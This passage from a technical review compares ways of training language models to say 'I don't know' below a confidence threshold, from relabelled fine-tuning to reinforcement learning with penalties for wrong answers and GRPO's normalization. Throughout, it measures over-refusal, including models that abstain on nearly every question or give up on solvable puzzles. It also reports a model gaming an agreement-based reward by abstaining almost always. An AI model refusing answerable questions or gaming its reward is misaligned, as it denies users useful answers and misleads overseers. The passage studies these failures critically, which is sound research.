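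The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on MMLU.

| Method | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy among answered questions | Zhu and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | about 0% | 67% | 0 |
| Prompt allowing refusal | 50.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 75% | 15.6 |
| Plain relabelling | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 75% | 20.4 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% | 85% | 34.0 |

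CRaFT gave far fewer wrong answers than plain relabelling, but it also gave fewer right ones, even though it was designed to reduce over-refusal. The same happened in seven of the eight combinations of model and test set. The score still rose in all eight because it is the percentage of right answers minus a penalty times the percentage of wrong ones. The penalty is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, which is about 2 here and implies a threshold of 0.67.

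CRaFT withheld 10.6 points more right answers and 12.0 points more wrong ones than plain relabelling did. It is therefore better for users with thresholds above about 0.47, and worse below that. Some of the gain comes from better discrimination, since CRaFT answered nearly as many questions as the model that was only allowed to refuse, and got more right and far fewer wrong.

The advantage disappeared on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries not used in training. Llama-3-8B scored 0.4 with CRaFT and 5.0 when the prompt simply allowed it to refuse. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) still lists excessive refusal and continued hallucination as possible results of such tuning, and tries to avoid both by choosing training examples according to the model's internal beliefs.

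### Models that answer from retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers. The model's chance of being right then depends on what the search finds, so a label based on the question alone can be wrong from the start. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested refusal tuning in this setting in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*. They measured over-refusal by taking the questions the model could answer reliably without documents and calculating the share it declined.

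| Qwen-2.5-7B | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One relevant, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal tuning | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| Tuning with irrelevant documents | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

Irrelevant documents alone made the untuned model decline more than a third of the questions it should have answered, and R-Tuning nearly doubled that share. Zhou and colleagues reduced the share by putting irrelevant documents into the training prompts. They trained the model to give the correct answer if it knew it without help, and to refuse otherwise. With ten irrelevant documents, their method raised the share of replies that were either right answers or proper refusals from 29% before tuning to 62%, compared with 46% for R-Tuning.

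When one of the documents was useful, this training lowered the share of right answers and proper refusals to 79%, from 86% for the untuned model. The model had seen only irrelevant documents in training, so it had learned to decline whenever its own knowledge fell short, even if one of the documents contained the answer. Adding relevant documents to the training prompts, always with the correct answer as the target, removed over-refusal but produced models that never declined.

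### Making the label depend on the threshold

Relabelling can also produce a threshold-conditioned model. The trainer puts t in the prompt and includes each question several times, with a label that depends on t. A question answered correctly in six of ten samples gets these labels:

| Correct samples | Label at t = 0.5 | Label at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | Answer | Answer |
| 6 of 10 | Answer | "I don't know" |
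| 2 of 10 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

The two prompts for the question in the middle row differ only in t, so the model must use t to give the correct reply to both.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model in essentially this way in 2024. They combined datasets for ten cutoffs from 0.1 to 1.0 and added another dataset in which every reply was a refusal. Each prompt stated a "knowledge expression confidence level", which was 1.1 minus the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.8 became a level of 0.3, so a lower level meant the model should be more cautious.

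The combined model performed about as well as models tuned separately for each cutoff. At the strictest cutoff, it answered correctly or properly refused on 75.9% of the TriviaQA questions, compared with 74.8% for the model tuned for that cutoff. A single model could therefore replace several separately tuned ones.

It is less clear that the model followed the number as a probability. The number in the prompt selected among settings that the model had seen in training, and a user could not read it as a chance of being right. The scoring also changed with the cutoff. At a cutoff of 1.0, declining a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as a proper refusal. A good score therefore doesn't establish that the answers given at t = 0.8 were right more than 80% of the time.

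Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, trained OLMo 3 7B with labels that depended on the threshold t, and got weaker results than the earlier work. After training at two thresholds, the model did not follow other thresholds consistently, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as t rose, but it failed a test that Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions did not agree well enough with the rule used to label its training data. Moon trained this version only once, so the result is tentative.

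The method has several likely weaknesses, and the first is noisy labels. If a question has q = 0.6, the model will still answer it correctly at least eight times out of ten in about 17% of cases, and the question will be labelled "answer" at t = 0.8. The problem is worse at high thresholds, because a question with q = 0.9 will be answered correctly ten times out of ten in about 35% of cases, which would pass even a cutoff of 0.99. Telling a q of 0.95 from one of 0.99 would take far more samples.

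Many examples also teach the model nothing about t. Between t = 0.5 and t = 0.8, the label changes only for questions with five, six or seven correct samples. If the model gets most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong, it can match almost all the labels while ignoring the threshold. Labels close to a cutoff are also most likely to become outdated during tuning, and using more thresholds creates more such labels.

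Another problem, which more samples would not solve, is that the model learns the majority label when it can't tell questions apart. Suppose it always gets 60% of the questions in a group right and always gets the other 40% wrong, but can't tell which are which. At t = 0.8, 60% of the labels are "answer", so the model learns to answer the whole group. But it should abstain, because its chance of being right on any one of these questions is only 0.6.

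In principle, the trainer could correct this by labelling each individual answer as right or wrong and giving each "I don't know" example λ times the weight of an answer. At t = 0.8 the penalty λ is 4, so the "I don't know" examples would outweigh the answers by 1.6 to 0.6 and the model would learn to abstain. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for wrong answers applies the same weighting through the reward. It also scores answers the model gives during training, so the labels reflect what the model currently knows.

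## Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning needs no relabelled examples. The trainer scores right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these scores set a confidence threshold even if the prompt doesn't mention one.

### The threshold built into the reward

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns r and a wrong answer loses λ. An answer with probability q of being right is worth q − λ(1 − q) points on average, or (1 + λ)q − λ. Answering is better than abstaining when this is more than r, which gives

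$$q>\frac{r+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

When the reward for abstaining, r, is 0, the confidence threshold is the usual λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Different rewards can give the same threshold. For example, a penalty of 3 with no reward for abstaining gives 0.75, as does a penalty of 1 with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining. The model should never answer if r is 1 or more, and should always answer if r is −λ or less.

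Comparing the replies in a rollout group applies this rule automatically. Every abstention scores r, which is above the group's average exactly when the attempts average less than r. This happens when the share of correct attempts is below (r + λ)/(1 + λ). Training therefore makes abstention more likely on questions where the share is below this threshold and less likely where it is above. A group of only abstentions has no effect because every reply scores the same.

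### TruthRL: a threshold of one half

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the simplest version, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. By the formula, the threshold is 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-outcome reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. An abstention then scores the same as a wrong answer, so the threshold is 0.

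Under the two-outcome reward, which never scores an abstention higher than a mistake, the abstention rate quickly fell to almost zero during training. Under the three-outcome reward, the model kept abstaining. Its abstention rate rose over training in groups that contained only mistakes and abstentions, and fell in groups that also contained a right answer.

The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions supplied with search results. The table shows how Llama 3.1 8B did on CRAG's test questions when given retrieved documents.

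| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Relabelled examples (R-Tuning) | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| Two-outcome reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

Compared with the two-outcome reward, the three-outcome reward lowered the share of right answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1. The two-outcome model is better only if a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. On hard questions that almost no method got right, the three-outcome model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-outcome model answered nearly all of them wrong.

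The results were weaker on MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts. The Llama model, which was trained only on CRAG, answered 8.2% of these questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly when given no documents. Only about a third of its answers were right, although its reward should have trained it to answer only when it was more likely to be right than wrong.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards (r) of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, which imply thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. As the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. They conclude that r = 0 is best because it gave the highest score, but that score was right minus wrong answers, which is the same as the training reward with r = 0. If the test also gives half a point for abstaining, the model trained with r = 0.5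 does best, with about 52 points per 100 questions against 49 for the model trained with r = 0. If abstaining loses half a point, the model trained with r = 0 still does best, with about 25 points against 23 for the model trained with r = −0.5.

The choice of grader also affects what the model learns. In the main experiments, another language model judged the answers. When a simple rule-based checker replaced it, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. The checker probably rejected many correct answers that were worded differently from the answer key, so training penalized them and pushed the model to abstain.

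### Reinforced Hesitation: one model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty between training runs. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on Knights and Knaves puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to work out from the statements of five to seven islanders which are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. Even in the smallest puzzles, a blind guess has only a 1-in-32 chance of being right.

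The six runs used penalties (λ) of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.95. With no penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. The paper reports that wrong answers fell below 2% with penalties of 1, 2 and 5, but its figures for λ = 1 (77.5% right answers and 19.5% abstentions) leave 3% wrong. At λ = 10, fewer than 1% of replies were wrong. The penalized models that still answered abstained on roughly 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they weren't abstaining at random.

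In the run at λ = 10, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of about 300. By the end, this had dropped to about 10%, while the model still abstained on more than 95% of the hard puzzles. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model was learning where to abstain and had not lost its ability to solve puzzles. At λ = 20, the model did not recover and abstained on everything.

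The reward may explain this. At λ = 10, answering has a positive expected reward only if the model is right more than 10 times in 11. Few attempts are that reliable early in training, so abstaining is the better choice. As long as the model still answers occasionally, each right answer scores far above the rest of its group, and the model can start answering more often as it improves. Once it stops answering altogether, every response scores zero, so training has no higher-scoring response to reinforce.

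The collapse at λ = 20 was a failure of training, because some puzzles were worth answering even at that penalty. The λ = 10 model answered about two-thirds of the puzzles and got more than 99% of those right, well above the 95% that λ = 20 requires. On other questions, abstaining on everything can be close to correct. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained the same model on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the λ = 10 version abstained on 99.6% of them. The λ = 5 version answered only 7% and was right on 87% of those, so there were probably very few questions on which the model could beat the 91% that λ = 10 requires.

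It is less clear that the puzzle models learned to judge their answers. The prompt told them to say "I don't know" if they couldn't finish within about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and the untrained model exceeded that limit on about 90% of the hard puzzles. A reply that was too long or unreadable lost 1.5λ, more than a wrong answer did. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that the researchers read, the stated reason was time or effort, for example "This is taking too long". The models may therefore have learned partly when to give up on a long calculation, rather than how to judge a finished answer.

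Some models abstained too early. The λ = 0 model solved one puzzle on every attempt, but the λ = 10 model abstained on it 72% of the time, in one case after nearly reaching the solution by the same reasoning.

### Scoring each model under every penalty

If the penalty in training sets a threshold, each model should do best when the test uses the penalty it was trained with. Mohamadi and colleagues checked this by scoring all six puzzle models under all six penalties. The table gives approximate scores per question for three of the models, calculated from the rates of right and wrong answers that the paper's figures imply.

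| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at penalty 0 | At penalty 1 | At penalty 10 | At penalty 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at λ = 0 | 83.7% | 16.0% | 0.84 | 0.68 | −0.76 | −2.36 |
| Trained at λ = 1 | 77.5% | 3.0% | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Trained at λ = 10 | 66.5% | 0.5% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Of these three, the λ = 0 model is best when mistakes carry no penalty, the λ = 1 model is best at a penalty of 1, and the λ = 10 model is best at penalties of 10 and 20. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 loses about 6 right answers per 100 puzzles but avoids 13 wrong ones, which is worthwhile once the penalty reaches about half a point. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 10 loses 11 right answers but avoids only 2.5 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only when the penalty is more than about 4 points.

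The model trained at the test penalty does not always score highest. The model trained with a penalty of λ = 20 scores 0 when tested at that penalty, far below the λ = 10 model. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the model trained at the test penalty scores highest at three of five penalties, and a model trained at the next lower penalty leads at the other two by 0.01 points or less. Models trained at neighbouring penalties can therefore score almost the same.

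### Changing the reward for abstaining

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the penalty at 1 and varied r, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Qwen3 4B: right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
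| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

Neither model abstained at a threshold of 0.25, as expected, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% at a threshold of 0.375 to 78% at 0.5. Its forced accuracy before training, 46.8%, lies between those thresholds. A model that couldn't tell which of its answers were more likely to be right would switch from answering everything to answering nothing as the threshold passed its forced accuracy, and Granite came close to doing this. Qwen had a forced accuracy of 67.5%. Its abstention rate changed more gradually, and 82% of the answers it gave at the highest threshold were right.

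So a trainer can't predict from the reward alone how often a model will abstain. The figures are also rough because the test sets had only about 100 questions.

Granite never learned to abstain on MATH when trained with r = −0.25. Before training, it answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight replies contains an abstention, so there is almost never one to reward during training.

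Jha and colleagues got around this by first fine-tuning the model on examples relabelled "I don't know". Raising the abstention reward r from −0.95 to 0 then increased abstention from 5.4% to 96.1%. But the fine-tuning also made the model worse at solving the problems. Even at r = −0.95 it got only 25% of them right, about half as many as before any training. At r = 0 it answered only about 4% of the problems and still got roughly half of those wrong.

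### Rewards that depend on the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether the question is impossible or easy. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the reward depend on how often the other replies in the group succeed. If a share p of the attempts is right, abstaining earns 1 − 2p points, which is 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

This change leaves the threshold at 0.5. With a penalty of 1, answering is worth 2p − 1 on average and abstaining is worth 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. These are equal only when p is 0.5. The gap between them is twice as large as before, so training pushes the model harder in the same direction.

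If the new reward goes straight into the group calculation, the model learns less from a rare right answer on a hard question. Take a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. Under the fixed reward, the group averages −0.5 points. If each abstention gets 0.67 points instead of 0, the average rises to −0.33 and the scores are more spread out. An answer's advantage is usually its distance from the average divided by the spread, so the right answer's advantage drops from about 2.1 to 1.5. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points. TIAR therefore calculates advantages from the fixed reward and then adds 1 − 2p to the abstentions only.

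TIAR was tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of question sets with many questions a model should decline, such as those with false premises or missing information. With Llama 3.1 8B, TIAR scored higher than TruthRL's fixed reward on only 17 of 31 sets, and average accuracy was almost unchanged. Each result comes from one training run of 20 steps. Much of the benchmark also tests the separate skill of noticing a faulty question. The case for changing the reward this way is weak so far.

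Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, changed the rewards for both answering and abstaining. They measured the model's confidence in an answer as the average probability it gave to the tokens it wrote. They then reduced the reward for answering by half the squared difference between this confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer with confidence 0.9 loses 1.41 points, while one with confidence 0.3 loses 1.05. A right answer with confidence 0.9 earns almost a full point.

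The reward for abstaining again depends on the group, but it accounts for the small number of attempts. CalibraRL treats every success rate as equally likely at first, updates this with the right and wrong answers in the group, and calculates the probability that the true rate is below a cutoff, normally 0.5. The reward for abstaining is that probability minus 0.5, so it ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. If the group contains one wrong answer and no right ones, the probability is 0.75 and abstaining earns 0.25 points. With one right answer and five wrong ones, the probability is about 0.94 and abstaining earns 0.44. The break-even point is slightly above one half because the confidence term slightly increases the penalty for mistakes.

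The researchers compared CalibraRL with TruthRL on three question-answering benchmarks, giving both the same retrieved documents. Average accuracy among answered questions rose from 64.6% to 68.7% with Llama 3 8B, and from 60.3% to 65.2% with Qwen2.5 7B. With Llama, the gain came from answering fewer questions. The reported scores imply that right answers fell from 42% to 36% of all questions and wrong answers from 20% to 14%, changes that cancel out at a penalty of 1. Qwen's results did improve, with right answers rising by about 2 percentage points and wrong answers falling by about 4.

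Changing CalibraRL's cutoff had little consistent effect, so it isn't a reliable way to choose the threshold. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.75 made Llama's answers more accurate on Natural Questions, changed little on TriviaQA and had mixed effects on the third benchmark. The cutoff also can't produce very strict thresholds, because abstaining never earns more than half a point. Apart from the small confidence term, answering therefore always has the higher expected reward when q is above 0.75.

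### Agreement in place of correctness

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, rewarded the model for matching its stated confidence to the agreement among its answers. In their method, FISCORE, the model outputs an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and "unsure" counts as an abstention. The trainer samples ten replies and uses a separate model to group answers that mean the same thing. A reply earns a point for "sure" if at least five of the ten share its answer, or for "unsure" if fewer do.

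The formula with r and λ doesn't apply to this reward because the cutoff is based on whether the model's answers agree, not whether they are correct. A model can earn the full confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer ten times and saying it is sure, or by giving ten different answers and calling each one unsure. When the researchers used the confidence reward alone, the model did roughly the latter and abstained on almost every question. They had to add a separate reward for correct answers, which, unlike the confidence reward, needs an answer key.

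With both rewards, FISCORE did well outside its training data. After training on ParaRel, Llama 3 8B expressed certainty and answered correctly on 61.7% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 26.3% after R-Tuning. Before training, its accuracy was 68.4% when forced to answer. On a score that combines answering questions the original model could answer with abstaining on those it couldn't, FISCORE got 70.8 and R-Tuning 49.5. On ParaRel itself, R-Tuning scored higher, with 79.0 against 74.3.

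### One operating point per model

| Method | Reward for abstaining | Points lost for a wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-outcome reward | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reinforced Hesitation | 0 | 0 to 20, fixed for each model | 0 to 0.95 |
| Rewarding Intellectual Humility, on MedMCQA | −0.5 to 0.3, fixed for each model | 1 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
| TIAR | 1 minus twice the group's success rate | 1 | 0.5 |
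| CalibraRL | −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the group | 1 to 1.5, depending on confidence | Slightly above 0.5 |
| FISCORE | 1 if fewer than five of ten answers agree | None beyond the missed reward for a right answer | Agreement of five in ten |

In all of these methods, as in most relabelling methods, the trainer fixes the threshold, and changing it requires another training run. TIAR and CalibraRL adjust the reward to the question, but neither considers how bad a mistake would be for the person asking. Some prompts in Reinforced Hesitation stated the penalty, but it was the same throughout each run, so the model did not need to use that information. Each training run on the medical questions took 21 to 33 GPU-hours for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

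Keeping several models is one way around this. Mohamadi and colleagues put each puzzle to the λ = 10 model first and, whenever a model abstained, passed the puzzle to the one with the next lower penalty, down to λ = 0. This got 88.1% of the puzzles right, more than any of the models alone, with 2.2 queries on average. But 11.5% of the final answers were wrong, because the λ = 0 model answers whatever the others abstain on. Asking the same model again after an abstention also weakens its threshold. With up to 64 attempts, the λ = 1 model's right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but its wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%.

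A single model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt would be more flexible and take less compute to train than a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one by varying the penalty from prompt to prompt, but its abstention rate changed much less with the penalty than the rate across their separately trained models did.

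## Why a single model trained on many thresholds first ignored them

The obvious way to train a model to follow a stated threshold is to draw a threshold t at random for each training question, state it in the prompt, and penalize a wrong answer by t/(1 − t). Two research groups tried this, and each got a model whose abstention rate depended little or not at all on the stated threshold.

### The two failures

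Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) called the recipe Explicit Risk Thresholding in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. (This Wu is not the first author of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*.) They drew t uniformly between 0 and 1 and used the prompt wording Kalai and colleagues proposed. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and tested it every ten steps, up to step 60, on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American competition.

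The model abstained about equally often regardless of the threshold t in the prompt. Even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, it abstained so much that it often got fewer problems right than a model trained with plain right-or-wrong rewards. At t = 1 it still gave some wrong answers. The model did learn some general caution, and its wrong answers became rarer during training, but its ratio of right to wrong answers did not improve as t rose.

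Wu and colleagues suggested that drawing thresholds from the whole range makes the optimization too noisy for the model to find a coherent strategy. They described these experiments as preliminary and turned to a method in which the model reports its confidence.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the recipe with another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found the same failure. Half of the 30,000 training questions were mathematics problems, and half came from an existing dataset that supplies each question with a set of paragraphs, sometimes without the relevant ones. Five passes through this data take about 590 steps, so the training was much longer than 60 steps. The model still abstained at nearly the same rate at t = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 throughout training.

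The other attempt was the Reinforced Hesitation run mentioned above. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH and drew the penalty λ from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Each prompt began with a line giving the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". They compared this model with five others, each trained at only one of these penalties.

The separately trained models abstained on 0.1%, 6.1%, 8.2%, 13.0% and 34.4% of the problems as the penalty rose, a range of about 34 percentage points. The single model's abstention rate rose by only 8 points. Because it still rose with the penalty, this is a milder failure than the one with Explicit Risk Thresholding. The comparison depends heavily on the λ = 10 model. Without it, the range across the separate models is 13 points, which is closer to the single model's 8.

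### Collapse to the average penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues explain their result by working out what training rewards if a model ignores the penalty in the prompt. Suppose the model gets a share C of the questions right and a share W wrong, whatever the prompt states. Its average score over all prompts is

$$\mathbb{E}[C-\lambda W]=C-\bar\lambda\,W,$$

where λ̄ is the average penalty. Training with a fixed penalty of λ̄ would maximize exactly the same quantity. So unless the model learns to use the number in the prompt, training on many penalties amounts to training on their average.

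In the MATH run, the average penalty was (0 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 10)/5 = 3.6, which implies a threshold of 3.6/4.6, or about 0.78. To check the explanation, the researchers trained another model with the penalty fixed at 3.6. The single model trained on all five penalties behaved much like the fixed-penalty model during training. The fixed-penalty model scored slightly better, so stating the penalty in the prompt had brought no overall benefit.

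Under the recipe that Wu and colleagues used, the average penalty is infinite. For t drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, it is

$$\int_0^1\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=\lim_{s\to1}\bigl[-\ln(1-s)-s\bigr]=\infty.$$

The average threshold is only 0.5, but the penalty grows so fast near t = 1 that rare, extreme draws outweigh all the others. A model that ignores t and ever makes a mistake therefore has an expected score of minus infinity. The best it can do is abstain on every question, for a score of 0. (A real run draws a finite number of thresholds, so its average penalty is finite too. With t capped at 0.9 the expected average is about 1.6, at 0.99 it is 3.7 and at 0.999 it is 5.9.)

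This might explain the excessive caution in that experiment, but it can't explain why the model ignored t. He et al. set t to 0 for a tenth of the questions and drew it from 0 to 0.9 for the rest, so the average penalty was only about 1.4, and the recipe still failed.

The averaging argument also doesn't explain why a model would keep ignoring a number that could help it score higher. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first and more complicated ones later, if at all. Their scores suggest that the model also had little to gain from using the number. The table gives the average score of each of the five separately trained models over the five penalties, as if that one model had handled every prompt.

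| Model used | Average score per problem |
|---|---|
| Trained at λ = 0 | 0.50 |
| Trained at λ = 1 | 0.65 |
| Trained at λ = 2 | 0.65 |
| Trained at λ = 5 | 0.64 |
| Trained at λ = 10 | 0.55 |
| At each penalty, the model trained for it | 0.68 |

Using the λ = 2 model at every penalty earns only about 0.03 points less per problem than switching models, and most of that loss comes at a penalty of 10. The λ = 0 model already solved 88% of the problems, so the penalty changed the right decision on only a few. A model could therefore be moderately cautious at every penalty and still earn nearly all the available reward.

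### Limited capacity

Another possible explanation is that one model can't hold all the required strategies at once. Mohamadi and colleagues argued this about their puzzle models, each of which did best under penalties close to the one it was trained with. They wrote that a model with a limited number of parameters has to commit to one trade-off between right and wrong answers.

The argument is somewhat convincing for long reasoning problems, because the puzzle models trained with higher penalties also wrote shorter solutions and gave up sooner. A single model would have to adjust both how long it works and whether it submits the result.

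But other experiments suggest that limited capacity was not the main obstacle. Cheng and colleagues had used relabelled examples to tune one model for ten levels of caution, and it did about as well as models tuned separately for each level. A later study by He and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a modified reward to get a single model to abstain more as t rose. That model had 4 billion parameters, the same as the models that failed. One model may still do slightly worse than several specialized models, but limited capacity can't explain why it would hardly respond to the threshold.

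### How the penalty disappears from the training signal

He and colleagues trace the failure of Explicit Risk Thresholding to one step in the training algorithm. That algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), calculates the advantage of each reply in a rollout group as

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma},$$

where R_i is the reply's score, R̄ is the group's average score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores in the group. Dividing by σ puts every group on a similar scale.

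The division makes training less sensitive to the size of the rewards, which often helps. In a tool-use experiment in *GDPO* (2026), a small model trained without the division was about as accurate as one trained with ordinary GRPO, but 0% of its replies were in the correct format, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO. But the division also hides differences in size that matter. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of one group of replies with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and another with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The second group's replies are nearly equal in quality, yet they get much the same advantages as the first group's.

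With a stated threshold, the size of the penalty is the information that the model needs. Consider a group in which only two different scores occur, a higher one H and a lower one L, and let ρ be the share of replies that score H. The average is ρH + (1 − ρ)L. A reply with the higher score is therefore (1 − ρ)(H − L) above the average, and a reply with the lower score is ρ(H − L) below it. The standard deviation is

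$$\sigma=(H-L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

The gap H − L appears in both the distance and the standard deviation, so it cancels:

$$A_H=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},\qquad A_L=-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

Only the proportions remain. Take a group of eight with six right answers and two wrong ones, so that ρ is 0.75.

| | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Score of a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
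| Group average | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 4.33 |
| Right answer, distance from average | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Wrong answer, distance from average | −1.5 | −7.5 |
| Right answer, after the division | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Wrong answer, after the division | −1.73 | −1.73 |

Before the division, training pushes five times as hard against a wrong answer at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.5. After it, training pushes equally hard in both cases, and would do so even at t = 0.999, where a wrong answer loses 999 points. This is probably why the infinite average penalty did not make Wu and colleagues' model abstain on everything.

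For example, in a group of two replies, an answer and an "I don't know", the division makes the answer's advantage +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, at any t above 0. The average advantage is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so training encourages answering whenever q is above one half, whatever threshold the prompt states. Without the division, the answer's advantage is 1/2 if it is right and −λ/2 if it is wrong, so the average is positive exactly when q is above λ/(1 + λ), which is t.

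Larger groups can preserve some of the signal when they contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a group has four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. Two-thirds of the answers are right, so if that share reflects q, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. After the division, an abstention still has an advantage of −0.30 at t = 0.5 and +0.42 at t = 0.9. The penalty determines whether the abstention's score of 0 is above or below the group's average, and the division can't change that.

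With positive thresholds, only groups with all three outcomes carry information about the penalty's size. If every reply in a group has the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When He and colleagues counted the groups during training, those with three different scores were rare and became rarer. Eventually most groups had a single score, and most of the others had two.

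This is likely to happen as a model becomes more consistent. For example, if each reply to a question has a 70% chance of being right, a 20% chance of being wrong and a 10% chance of abstaining, nearly half of all groups of eight replies will contain all three outcomes. If the chances are 95%, 4% and 1%, only about 2% of groups will.

### Testing the explanation

To test their account, He and colleagues put the division back into their working method, and the abstention rates at different thresholds nearly coincided again. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method also multiplies all the rewards at a given t by a common factor, which the division cancels. The test was therefore close to a second run of Explicit Risk Thresholding and mainly confirms that the failure repeats.

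Another of their runs is a cleaner comparison because it kept the original penalty of t/(1 − t) and left out only the division. The abstention rates in this run separated fairly early, although they fluctuated sharply. The researchers trained each version once, but the contrast with the overlapping curves is strong evidence that the division was a major cause of the failure in their setting.

They also tried keeping the division and sampling 16 replies per question instead of 8. Larger groups are more likely to contain all three outcomes, but doubling the size takes about twice as much computation. On the paragraph-based questions, groups with all three outcomes still soon disappeared. On the mathematics problems, more of them remained, but the abstention rates still largely overlapped. It is not surprising that this helped so little, because in the example with chances of 95%, 4% and 1%,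 doubling the group size raises the share of three-outcome groups from 2% to only 7%.

The division doesn't completely remove the effect of the reward's size. TruthRL also used GRPO, and its models still gave fewer wrong answers when the reward for abstaining was higher. Each of those models was trained with the same reward values on every question, so even a weak signal could add up over the run. A threshold-conditioned model has to connect a weak signal to a number that changes with every prompt, which is harder.

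Removing the division is not always enough, either. In one run without it, He and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 1 − t, so that a right answer earned 1 − t points and a wrong one lost t. The abstention rates again nearly coincided. Part of the reason is that a right and a wrong answer are then always exactly 1 point apart, so a group containing only those two outcomes again has the same advantages at every t. In groups that include abstentions, the average advantage of answering is still positive only when q is above t. In the two-reply example it is (q − t)/2, which at t = 0.9 is a tenth of its value under the original penalty. The model still failed to learn from this signal, so the signal's strength matters too.

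### A failure without the division

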